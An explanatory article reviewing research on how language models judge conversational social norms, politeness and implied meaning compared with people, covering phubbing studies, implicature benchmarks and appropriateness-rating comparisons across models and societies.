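# Whether language models judge social norms in conversation as people do

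## What a judgment about a conversational norm involves

Social norms are a group's shared expectations about how to behave, which its members uphold by approving or disapproving of what people do. Many govern conversation, such as how to greet someone, when to speak, whether a question needs an answer, and which jokes go too far. People apply these norms quickly and mostly without stating them, and a remark that is acceptable in one setting can offend in another. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now make similar judgments whenever a user asks whether a message sounds rude or lets a model draft the reply. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) argues that AI assistants need to anticipate how people will judge behaviour, since a system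 that misjudges the norms can disrupt the interaction it should support. Researchers test whether models can do this by giving people and models the same situations and comparing their answers.

### Norms, breaches and sanctions

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by what people expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that the others might punish or reward them.

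Suppose a person answers a text message while a friend is talking. The rule against this is a social norm in their group of friends if most of the group know the rule and prefer to follow it if the others follow it and expect them to do the same. Someone who learns that all the others text during conversations has much less reason to follow the rule. This conditional preference separates a social norm from a moral conviction, which a person may act on whatever others do, and from a habit such as brushing one's teeth. The group can be as small as a few people, so the rule may be a norm in one circle of friends and not in another.

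Bicchieri's definition is narrower than everyday usage. It covers only situations in which individual interests clash but everyone could gain from cooperating, and she classes rules of etiquette as conventions, which people have little reason to break. The text message fits her definition because the phone user gains something by answering and the friend loses a listener. Survey psychologists tend to drop this requirement. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) defines social norms as informal, widely shared rules that govern behaviour in a group or society.

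A conversational norm is a social norm about how to speak, listen, reply or address someone. Many concern paired actions, such as a question and its answer, in which the first leads people to expect the second. *Älypuhelin ja kasvokkaisen vuorovaikutuksen muuttuvat käytänteet* (Raudaskoski, Mantere and Valkonen, 2019), a Finnish article on smartphones in face-to-face talk, traces this idea to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. In the 1960s, he had people break such rules on purpose and found that the others often became angry.

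A violation is behaviour that members of the relevant group would judge to break a norm. A sanction is a reaction that penalises a violation. Bicchieri's examples run from gossip to open censure and ostracism; between friends, a pause or a joke about the phone may be enough. Groups also have metanorms, which are expectations about who should react to a violation and how. Bystanders can learn from a rebuke that a rule exists. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) found in an experiment that American participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist if a diner left a tray behind, and more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return it.

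Descriptive norms concern what people do, and injunctive norms concern what people think one should do. The two can differ widely. In reviewing earlier research for *Observing phubbing behaviors during casual and serious conversations*, Stevic, Liftinger and Matthes (2025) describe phubbing, or ignoring a conversation partner for one's phone, as widespread even though people find it rude. The question "Is it normal to answer a text while someone is talking?" can therefore be truthfully answered yes or no, depending on which kind of norm "normal" refers to.

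A person's own opinion can differ from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Each member of a group of friends might likewise not mind the phone but believe that the rest do.

### What changes the verdict on a text message

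Stevic and colleagues tested whether one part of the setting, the seriousness of the topic, affects how people judge phone use during a conversation. They showed 263 people videos of two women discussing either light topics, such as a neighbour's new dog, or serious ones, such as a failed exam. In half of the conditions, one woman used her phone twice, for 15 seconds each time, while the other spoke. Using the phone lowered the rating of how appropriately she behaved by about 3.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the topic made no detectable difference. The viewers had nothing at stake, and the result leaves open whether the place or the relationship between the speakers would matter more than the topic.

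Evidence on differences between societies is more limited. In *Cultural differences in perceiving co-present phone use as phubbing*, Büttner, Albath and Greifeneder (2025) gave 588 people in six countries 25 short descriptions of someone using a phone around other people. Participants in India, Kenya and Venezuela were somewhat more likely to feel snubbed than those in Austria, Belgium and the United Kingdom, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .065).

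The ages of the two friends may even reverse the judgment. Raudaskoski and colleagues filmed seven conversations among teenagers and young adults over coffee or a meal, and found that nobody objected when someone turned to a phone. They conclude that these groups have a new norm, under which it is a breach to make an issue of the phone. Still, a 24-year-old man in a related part of the study wrote that friends who were always on their phones at lunch made him feel boring. A model given only what the friends said aloud would have little evidence that anything was wrong.

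The judgment also depends on what each person knows. In another of the Finnish recordings, a seven-year-old girl asks her mother for the fourth time to help with a jigsaw puzzle. The mother, sitting behind her, seems to reply by asking how things are going "there", which makes no sense as an answer. The girl turns round, sees that her mother is talking to someone else on the phone, says "oho" (roughly, "oops") and gives up her request.

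The text message raises the same issue. If the friends are on a video call and the phone is out of view, the other friend may never learn of the breach and so cannot react to it. Bicchieri notes that some people keep to a norm only when a sanction is possible, so they are more tempted to use the phone when it is hidden. If the other friend said last week that the habit hurts, the phone user can no longer claim not to know this, although the behaviour is the same.

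The sender of the message has expectations too. Raudaskoski and colleagues cite a collection of Finnish text messages from 2005, mostly by young adults, in which replies arrived in under seven minutes on average and late ones often began with an explanation. The friend at the table can see that the phone user has a message to deal with, but the sender usually cannot see the friend. Anyone judging the phone user has to weigh one conversational norm against another.

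### A smartphone and a newspaper

Raudaskoski and colleagues showed in an experiment that small details can affect how people judge the same breach. They drew two comic strips, based on real recordings, in which an unseen speaker addresses a man called Matti and gets no answer. The strips differed only in what Matti is doing: he looks at a phone in one and reads a newspaper or book in the other. The researchers asked 112 university students to imagine being the speaker and rate how annoying the situation was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Half saw the phone strip first and half saw the other first, and nobody knew about the second strip until they had rated the first. After five exclusions, 107 answers remained.

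The students found it annoying to be ignored for either a phone or a newspaper, but the phone scored higher on average (3.87 versus 3.13). Just over half (52.3%) found the phone more annoying, and the rest rated the two equally.

The students' explanations are more informative than the averages. Several said that they could not tell what Matti was doing on his phone, whereas it is obvious why someone reading a newspaper is not answering. One wrote that they could not know what was so much more important than the speaker's concern, but could understand someone wanting to concentrate on a good book or homework. The researchers call this problem bystander inaccessibility, meaning that people nearby cannot see what the phone user is doing, how far along the activity is, or whether they may interrupt.

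The study is limited because all of the participants were students, annoyance is not quite the same as a judgment that someone broke a norm, and rating two nearly identical strips in a row encourages people to look for a difference. Order mattered somewhat, with a gap of 0.89 points when the phone came first and 0.59 when the newspaper did, but the gap appeared in both groups. A summary such as "Matti did not answer" would leave out the detail that led half of the students to rate the strips differently, so a fair test of a model has to include such details.

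### Three questions to put to a model

A language model learns about norms in roughly two stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text that includes novels, advice columns and arguments about other people's manners. Developers then train it further on human preferences, for instance by having people choose the better of two answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) take the success of current models as evidence that a detailed grasp of norms can come from text alone, without a body or a social life. However, the commercial models they tested had been through both stages, so the results cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the later training.

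Researchers can ask a language model for its own judgment of how appropriate it is to answer a text while a friend is talking, or ask it to predict what people would say on average. Strimling and colleagues had models predict the average rating Americans would give to each of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the averages than any of the 555 human participants.

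The people in that comparison each gave a personal rating, while the model's task was to predict the average. A participant with an unusual but sincere opinion therefore counts as inaccurate under this method. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks, but defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard as they perceive it. The Oregon landlords are a reason for doubt, because their own views differed completely from their beliefs about others. The result shows that GPT-4.5 predicts the human consensus very well, but not whether most people could do the same if asked.

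A model's behaviour towards users needs a separate test, because a model could correctly call it rude to ignore what a friend is saying and then answer a user's account of a bereavement with a list of errands. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people, which a model should recognise when it gives advice, from norms that apply to its own exchange with the user. Restaurant manners apply only between people, but a rule against raising someone's wealth or love life uninvited can also apply to the model.

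People may not hold a model to the standard they apply to each other, either. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports a study based on the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. Participants rated the decisions as less appropriate overall when a language model made them, but they considered the same division most appropriate whether a model or a person was choosing.

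### Measuring how close a model comes

Most comparisons use appropriateness ratings, which score how acceptable a behaviour is in a stated situation. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) points out that these ratings capture the injunctive side of norms. The study's American participants rated 37 behaviours from 0 to 9 in a range of common situations. Talking averaged 7.1 across the situations, fiddling with one's phone 5.1 and arguing 2.2. The table compares these human averages with the ratings of two invented models.

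| Behaviour | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Fiddling with one's phone | 5.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Arguing | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's ratings and the human averages, whether the ratings are too high or too low. Model A is 2 points too low every time, so its error is (2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.0. Model B is 2 points too low on talking, 2 points too high on the phone and exactly right on arguing, so its error is (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.3.

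Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from -1 to 1, regardless of their average or spread. The calculation uses each rating's distance above or below the average of its own list. People's three ratings average 4.8, and their distances from that average are 2.3, 0.3 and -2.6. Model A's ratings average 2.8 but have the same distances, so its correlation with people is 1. Model B's distances are 0.3, 2.3 and -2.6. Multiplying each one by the matching human distance and adding the products gives 8.14. Dividing that by 12.14, the sum of the squared distances (the same for both lists), gives Model B a correlation with people of 0.67.

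Model B has the lower mean absolute error, even though it ranks fiddling with a phone above talking. Model A's ratings correlate better with people's, although it would rate many acceptable things as rude. Model A is therefore more useful for choosing the politer of two replies, but its low ratings would mislead someone deciding whether a given reply will offend at all.

Real models show a milder form of Model A's fault. Eriksson and colleagues (2026) had four models predict average ratings in 90 societies on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. All four rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by an average of between 0.19 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 0.64 points (GPT-5.4). Their mean absolute errors were larger, at 0.68 to 0.93 points, so raising all of a model's ratings by the same amount would not have made them match people's. The models also understated the differences between societies,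 which is known as compression.

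## Reading politeness and implied meaning

To rate how appropriate a remark is, people first have to work out what the speaker meant. The same words can be a courtesy, a joke or a snub. "Good of you to join us" welcomes a colleague who has come in on a day off, but rebukes one who walks into a meeting half an hour late. Someone who takes the rebuke for a welcome misses the evidence that lateness breaks a norm in that office. Written messages lack the tone of voice that would help, and emoji are an uncertain substitute because older and younger people may read them differently.

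### Grice's theory of implied meaning

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation assume the others are cooperating, which includes telling the truth, keeping to the point and saying as much as the listener needs. When a reply seems to fall short of this, the listener looks for an implied meaning that would make it cooperative.

Suppose Maya asks, "Are you coming to the party tonight?" and Tom answers, "I have an exam tomorrow." Tom has not literally answered, but Maya assumes his reply is relevant, knows that people tend to stay in before an exam, and concludes that he is not coming. Grice called this kind of implied meaning a conversational implicature.

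Tom can still add, "But I'll drop in for an hour." He has not contradicted himself, because he never said he would stay at home. Linguists call this cancelling the implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, define implicature and cancellation by probability. A remark implies a belief if it makes that belief more probable than its opposite in the speakers' shared understanding, and a later remark cancels the belief if it lowers that probability. People use cancellation to repair offence, as when someone says "I'm only joking" to try to cancel an insult.

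### Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness

Grice's theory explains how Maya understands Tom, but not why he didn't simply say no. In 1987, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed that speakers are often protecting someone's face, or public self-image. Refusals, requests and criticisms all threaten face. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory's four strategies for these situations. The table applies them to someone who disliked a friend's poem and is asked, "How was my poem?"

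| Strategy | What the speaker does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Says it directly | "It was bad." |
| Positive politeness | Builds rapport by affirming the listener | "You have a great ear, so let's rework this one together." |
| Negative politeness | Limits the imposition by hedging or deferring | "I'm no expert, but the ending could perhaps be shorter." |
| Off-record | Hints, and so can deny the criticism | "It was interesting." |

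Positive politeness serves the listener's wish to be liked, and negative politeness serves their wish to be left alone. The choice between them depends on how much power each person has, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking. "Pass the salt" is fine between siblings, while a new employee who wants a month's leave will probably hedge. A close friend may find elaborate hedging cold.

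The off-record answer works only if the poet draws the implicature that the friend did not like the poem. To do that, the poet has to notice the missing praise and reason that a friend who liked the poem would have said so.

### How well models recover what a speaker meant

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested this with questions whose wording stays the same while the context changes. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks a daughter who is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks classmates, it implies that the student has not done the homework. Each item gives a question, a context and five possible implied comments, each plausible in some context. The right answer is the one that at least four of five human annotators chose.

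On a difficult subset of 400 items, the annotators scored 88% on average. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65% and GPT-5 at 62%. These figures exaggerate the gap in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose the items partly because annotators and models disagreed on them, and their four-out-of-five rule nearly guarantees a human average above 80%. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

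The models' errors still matter for judging manners, because one recurring mistake was to find hostility where people found none. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model that reads the offer this way would judge a kind remark to be rude. Instructions to interpret speakers charitably, or to reason through the context step by step, helped small models a good deal but made little difference to large ones. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar benefit for sarcasm. Giving one small model a summary of Grice's theory raised its accuracy on irony from 55% to 73%.

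Real conversation seems to be harder to interpret than invented examples. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared short made-up exchanges with excerpts from recorded telephone calls. People recognised the implied meaning in 91% of the made-up exchanges and 78% of the excerpts. The best scores by any model were 81% and 60%. In 72% of the telephone excerpts, people both recognised the implied meaning and dropped it once the speaker cancelled it. The best model did so in 40%. GPT-5.4 nearly always kept its interpretation after an irrelevant remark, but adjusted correctly to only 32% of the cancellations. A model with this weakness may keep treating a remark as an insult after the speaker has taken it back.

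There were only 50 telephone excerpts, and the human scores average five people's ratings, which evens out individual mistakes. The models' successes also call for some caution, because two models scored 100% on inferring "not all" from "some" without seeing the sentence, so they may have been relying on what is usually true.

White lies add a further difficulty, because the listener has to spot both the falsehood and the kind motive. A model that spots the falsehood but misses the motive would judge a kindness as deceit. For *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 conversations containing white lies and asked whether the statement was true and why the speaker made it. People scored above 85% on each type of question, so they must have got both right at least 70% of the time. The best models did so less than half the time. Only 12 people took part and the models date from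 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

### How people and models soften bad news

Choosing polite words is a different task from understanding them. In 2020, Erica Yoon and colleagues asked people what a speaker would say about someone's performance, such as a poem or a concert. They told people the speaker's true opinion, rated from 0 to 3 hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind, or both. People chose from eight replies, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind about a poor performance, people tended to choose a reply such as "It wasn't terrible."

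Yoon and colleagues explain this choice with a formula, which Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, later applied to language models. Each possible reply has a total value to the speaker:

total value = (w₁ × information) + (w₂ × kindness) + (w₃ × impression)

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true opinion. Kindness is the number of hearts the listener will expect on average. Impression is how well the reply conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent the speaker's priorities, and the speaker is more likely to choose replies with a higher total value.

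A simplified example leaves out the third term. Suppose the true opinion is 1 heart, and the listener takes "It was bad" to mean 0 or 1 heart with equal probability. The reply's information value is log(1/2) = -0.69, and its kindness value is 0.5. If "It wasn't terrible" could equally mean 1, 2 or 3 hearts, its values are log(1/3) = -1.10 and 2. A speaker who puts a weight of 0.9 on information and 0.1 on kindness gets -0.57 for "bad" and -0.79 for "wasn't terrible", and so prefers "bad". With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are -0.10 and 0.45, and the speaker prefers "wasn't terrible". "It was amazing" would be kinder, but a listener who took it to mean 3 hearts could not infer the true opinion.

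Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the eight-reply task to 11 models and calculated the rank correlation between how often people and models chose each reply. GPT-4o had the highest correlation at 0.75, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the smallest model. They examined Llama 3.3 70B in detail and found that it matched the main human pattern, preferring "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about the worst performances.

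Models differed clearly from people in two ways. People varied in their answers, whereas a model usually gave the same reply nearly every time, even when the researchers described the speaker as having a different background or occupation. Models also sometimes kept to soft wording when the goal was only to inform and people would say "It was bad."

Murthy and colleagues got a different result when they gave similar scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models moved further towards plain information than people did when the goal was to be informative, and further towards kindness when the goal was to be kind. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and rating scales. Both suggest that bluntness depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

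### Why people liked the models' replies

Zhao and Hawkins also ran the task without the eight options. They had 156 people write their own replies to the scenarios and collected replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They then asked another 156 people which replies they preferred. The evaluators chose the model's reply over the human one in 66% of comparisons. The preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative.

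Zhao and Hawkins then classified the politeness strategies in the replies. Two models suggested labels, and the researchers checked each one by hand. People and models both relied mainly on positive and negative politeness. But as the performance got better, people largely stopped hedging, while models continued to hedge. For a poem worth 2 hearts out of 3, one person wrote that it had merit and was "pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the poem, "but there's definitely room for improvement in a few places."

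A poet could infer from the model's reply that the speaker rated the poem lower than the actual 2 hearts. Zhao and Hawkins raise this risk but did not test whether listeners misjudge the speaker's opinion. The evaluators' preference does not rule it out, because they already knew the true rating and had no stake in the feedback. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators picked whichever reply sounded nicer. The strategies in preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly (p = .087), so it is unclear what the evaluators liked.

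The overuse of hedging may be specific to giving people feedback. Li and colleagues had copies of a DeepSeek model play Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify which of them are werewolves. Of the remarks that threatened another player's face, or public image, 88% were blunt. The study had no human comparison, and accusations are part of the game, but the result shows that models do not always hedge.

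### Recognising a bad reply and avoiding one

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether models that can recognise an inappropriate reply also avoid producing one. They gave models the same items in two roles. As listeners, the models judged an utterance that someone else had produced, and as speakers they had to supply a suitable one. The tasks concern whether an utterance fits the facts and the context, not whether it is polite, so they are only indirect evidence about manners.

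The first task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that there is no king. The second task concerned assumptions implied by small words. For example, "a sun" sounds odd because "a" suggests that there are several. In the third, models judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises, or filled in a missing colour so that it did. The study tested fourteen models, but only three of them on the first task. The table gives some of the results.

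| Task | Model | Correct as listener | Correct as speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in questions | GPT-4o | 63% | 38% |
| Choice of small words | Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Choice of small words | GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| Choice of small words | GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Choice of small words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |
| Deduction | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 69% |
| Deduction | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

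Many models, especially the smaller ones, did better as listeners than as speakers. One likely reason is that speaking involves more steps. To answer the question about the king, a model has to detect the false assumption, reject it and word the correction. As a listener, it only has to assess a finished answer.

Habit also seems to matter. In the task on small words, models tended to write "a" whether or not it was right. When the context called for "the", most of them wrote "a" but correctly objected to it in someone else's sentence. When "a" was right, the gap between judging and writing largely disappeared. If politeness works the same way, a model that habitually hedges could recognise that a hedge spoils a compliment and still add one. Nobody has yet tested this by having models both write and judge the same politeness items.

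Some of the listeners' advantage comes from the scoring. In the deduction task, a listener who guesses between true and false is right half the time, while a speaker has to find a suitable colour. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% as a listener, which is no better than guessing, and 3% as a speaker.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are exceptions to the general pattern because they always chose the right small word but made mistakes when judging other people's choices. GPT-4.1 was also better at completing deductions than at checking them. Claude's deduction scores are uninformative because most of its answers as a listener did not follow the required format.

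### What this means for using a model as a judge

Companies and researchers increasingly use LLM judges, language models that score what people or other models write. Sieker and Zarrieß's results suggest that judging well is weak evidence that a model will write well. A firm choosing a model to draft replies to complaints should test its drafts as well as its ability to pick out rude ones. The exceptions show that a model that writes well may still be an unreliable judge. Sieker and Zarrieß recommend checking a judge separately for each task, partly because the same model may follow the answer format in one task and ignore it in another.

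An LLM judge also needs the information that the human judges had. Li and colleagues used one to label the politeness strategy in each remark. It agreed with the researchers on 91% of the reworded remarks from the Werewolf game that both researchers had labelled the same way. It agreed with the human labels on only 70% of 135 feedback replies from Zhao and Hawkins's study, identifying all 31 blunt replies but just 1 of the 14 off-record hints. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the people who labelled the replies could see how many hearts the speaker had privately given the performance, and the model could not. Without that rating, a reply such as "It was interesting" looks like mild praise.

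## The same behaviour in different situations

People who understand what a speaker meant still have to judge whether it was acceptable in that setting. Friends who argue in a noisy bar may bother nobody, but in a lift the other passengers can't avoid hearing them. Researchers measure the effect of setting by asking people to rate the same behaviour in many situations. Models from 2025 predict the average of these ratings very well, but they predict how much people disagree less reliably.

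### Testing 37 behaviours in 15 situations

Price and Bouffard introduced the method in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974). They had 52 students judge 15 behaviours, including talking, mumbling and arguing, in each of 15 situations. Some behaviours were more acceptable overall than others, and some situations were stricter than others, a property they called situational constraint. Judgements also depended on the particular combination, so knowing how acceptable reading is in general and how strict a church is would not be enough to predict how people feel about reading in church.

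Strimling and colleagues tested models on a larger version of this design. They took the human ratings from the 2023 survey by Eriksson and colleagues, which paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, from a bar to a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of the 555 American participants rated ten behaviours in five situations on the 0-to-9 scale.

Six of the behaviours are ways of talking or common distractions from conversation. The table gives their average appropriateness across the situations, and how loud and aggressive people considered them (higher numbers mean louder or more aggressive).

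| Behaviour | Appropriateness | Loudness | Aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 7.06 | 3.85 | 2.12 |
| Fiddling with one's phone | 5.12 | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| Mumbling | 4.58 | 2.09 | 1.70 |
| Talking on the phone | 4.08 | 4.10 | 2.25 |
| Cursing | 3.08 | 3.91 | 4.28 |
| Arguing | 2.21 | 4.46 | 4.52 |

Eriksson and colleagues argue that people disapprove of behaviour that imposes on bystanders by being loud, aggressive or taking up space, but are more lenient if it is pleasant for the person doing it. This fits the low ratings for arguing and cursing. It explains less well why talking on the phone scores three points below talking, even though people consider the two about equally loud and aggressive. The Finnish experiment with the phone and the newspaper suggests that one reason is that people nearby cannot follow what a phone user is doing.

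The scenarios are short phrases such as "talk on a bus", which don't specify what is said or to whom. They test whether a model knows which behaviours are acceptable in different settings, and a model could do well on them but still misjudge a particular remark. Strimling and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for the conversational behaviours.

### How close the models came

Strimling and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August. The prompt asked for estimates to two decimal places and explained how to interpret the phrases, so that "writing on a bus" would mean writing while riding the bus. The researchers asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

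| Model | R² | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

R² is the square of the correlation between the model's estimates and the human averages. It is the share of the variation in the human averages explained by a straight-line formula based on the model's estimates. A value of 1 would mean that the formula gives every human average exactly.

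The last column compares each model's error with the distance between each participant's own ratings and the group average. Participants were at a disadvantage because they could answer only in whole numbers. Rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers made little difference, and the models were still closer to the group average than 96.0% to 99.6% of people. The results were also nearly the same when the researchers compared each person with the model on only the scenarios that person had rated.

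Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower partly because its answers clustered at seven values, including 1.25, 4.25, 6.75 and 7.85. None of the seven fell between 4.25 and 6.75, so if people's average was about 5.5, the nearest of these values was more than a point away.

### Why GPT-5 had the higher correlation but GPT-4.5 the smaller error

A model can have a high correlation and a large error if it ranks scenarios well but exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose people's averages for three scenarios are 3, 5 and 7. A model that estimates 2, 5 and 8 has an R² of 1, because the gaps between its estimates are proportional to the gaps between people's averages, but its mean absolute error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A second model that estimates 3.5, 4.5 and 7 has a smaller error, 0.33, but a lower R², 0.94, because its gaps are not proportional to people's.

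GPT-5 does seem to exaggerate. In their later study of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that its estimates for a society's scenarios were on average 1.58 times as spread out as people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 exaggerated least of the four models tested, at 1.33 times, and had the smallest error. Exaggerating less is probably not the only reason for its smaller error, because it also had the smallest tendency to rate everything too low. However, its correlation with people's ratings within a society was no better than GPT-5.4's and lower than the other two models'.

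The same split appears in moral judgments. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 727 Americans who had rated 144 moral scenarios from -4 to 4. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the average ratings (0.97), but the much smaller Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5).

Strimling and colleagues infer that ranking norms correctly and rating each one accurately are separate abilities, which may not improve together. Errors in the ratings are easier to correct. Anyone with some human ratings for comparison can shrink a model's estimates towards their average, which reduces the exaggeration without changing the order. Correcting the order would require better knowledge of the norms.

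### Mistakes the models share

The researchers listed GPT-4.5's ten largest errors and checked how the other models had rated the same scenarios. The table shows five of these scenarios, with the models' ratings calculated from the reported errors.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
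| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

Three of the models rated reading in church much lower than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these models interpreted the phrase as someone reading alone during a service, whereas people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. They add that understanding such phrases may require experience of how people behave in the places they mention.

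The second part of this explanation doesn't fit GPT-5, which also has no experience of church but rated reading there higher than people did. A simpler possibility is that the phrase is ambiguous. If some participants thought of a prayer book and others of a novel, their average rating would fall between the two, and a model's rating based on only one meaning would be too high or too low. Reading in class fits this account too, since a student may be reading the textbook or a magazine. So does writing at a job interview, which three models rated far too high and Claude far too low.

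Spelling out the meaning, for example as "reading a hymn aloud with the congregation", would test this directly. Strimling and colleagues did not try it, but Dillion and colleagues found that models matched people's moral judgments better on scenarios that people found clear. The models could also predict which scenarios people would find confusing, so a researcher could use a model to find ambiguous items before a survey.

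The explanation for mumbling is weaker. Strimling and colleagues argue that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, and that the models missed this exception to its generally bad reputation. But people rated mumbling lower at the movies (4.00) than on average across all situations (4.58), so they did not make an exception for the cinema. The models predicted strong disapproval when people disapproved only mildly.

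All four models were too approving of kissing at the movies. The researchers suspect this is because films and novels contain many romantic cinema scenes but seldom mention the people in the next seats, though nobody has tested this. It cannot explain a wider pattern in GPT-4.5's errors, which is that its estimates tended towards the ends of the scale where people as a group were lukewarm or divided. In seven of its ten worst cases, people's average was between 4.0 and 5.4, near the middle of the scale, but the model's estimate was above 7.3 or below 1.3.

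Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.48, so coming from the same company did not make their mistakes especially similar. A little of the correlation comes from uncertainty in the human averages, which have a typical standard error of 0.32 points. If an average is too high, all four models appear too low. But this uncertainty is small compared with the models' errors, so most of the correlation must have another source, such as similar training text.

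When models make the same errors, asking a second model is less useful. Someone who asked all four models about mumbling in a cinema would get four similar ratings, all well below people's own ratings.

### Asking people and models the same question

Participants gave their own views while the models predicted an average, and the survey's figures suggest that this is a serious objection to comparing their errors. A standard error of 0.32 from about 40 ratings implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 = 2 points, so the typical person's rating is roughly 1.6 points from the average. Someone who knew the average exactly but reported their own, different opinion would therefore often have twice the error of the models, which made it easier for the models to beat nearly all of the participants.

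The same four researchers addressed the objection in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), published in *Communications AI & Computing*. They gave 320 people the same task as the models, estimating the average American ratings for the scenarios, and compared their accuracy with that of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for the population's average.

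This answers the objection to the ranking, though the skill tested is rather artificial. In conversation, people need to notice when the other person has gone quiet, and they rarely need to express the public's view of mumbling as a number. Someone who estimates averages poorly may still be very good at noticing.

The models' advantage also depends on the population. GPT-5 was closer to the average than 99.1% of the Americans, but in the 90-society study it was closer than only 55% of respondents in the average society. The three newer models in that study ranged from 46% for GPT-5.4 to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. In some societies, GPT-5.4 did better than only 2% of people. The two studies used different scenarios and rating scales, so the drop from 99.1% to 55% doesn't precisely measure how much harder other societies are for the model.

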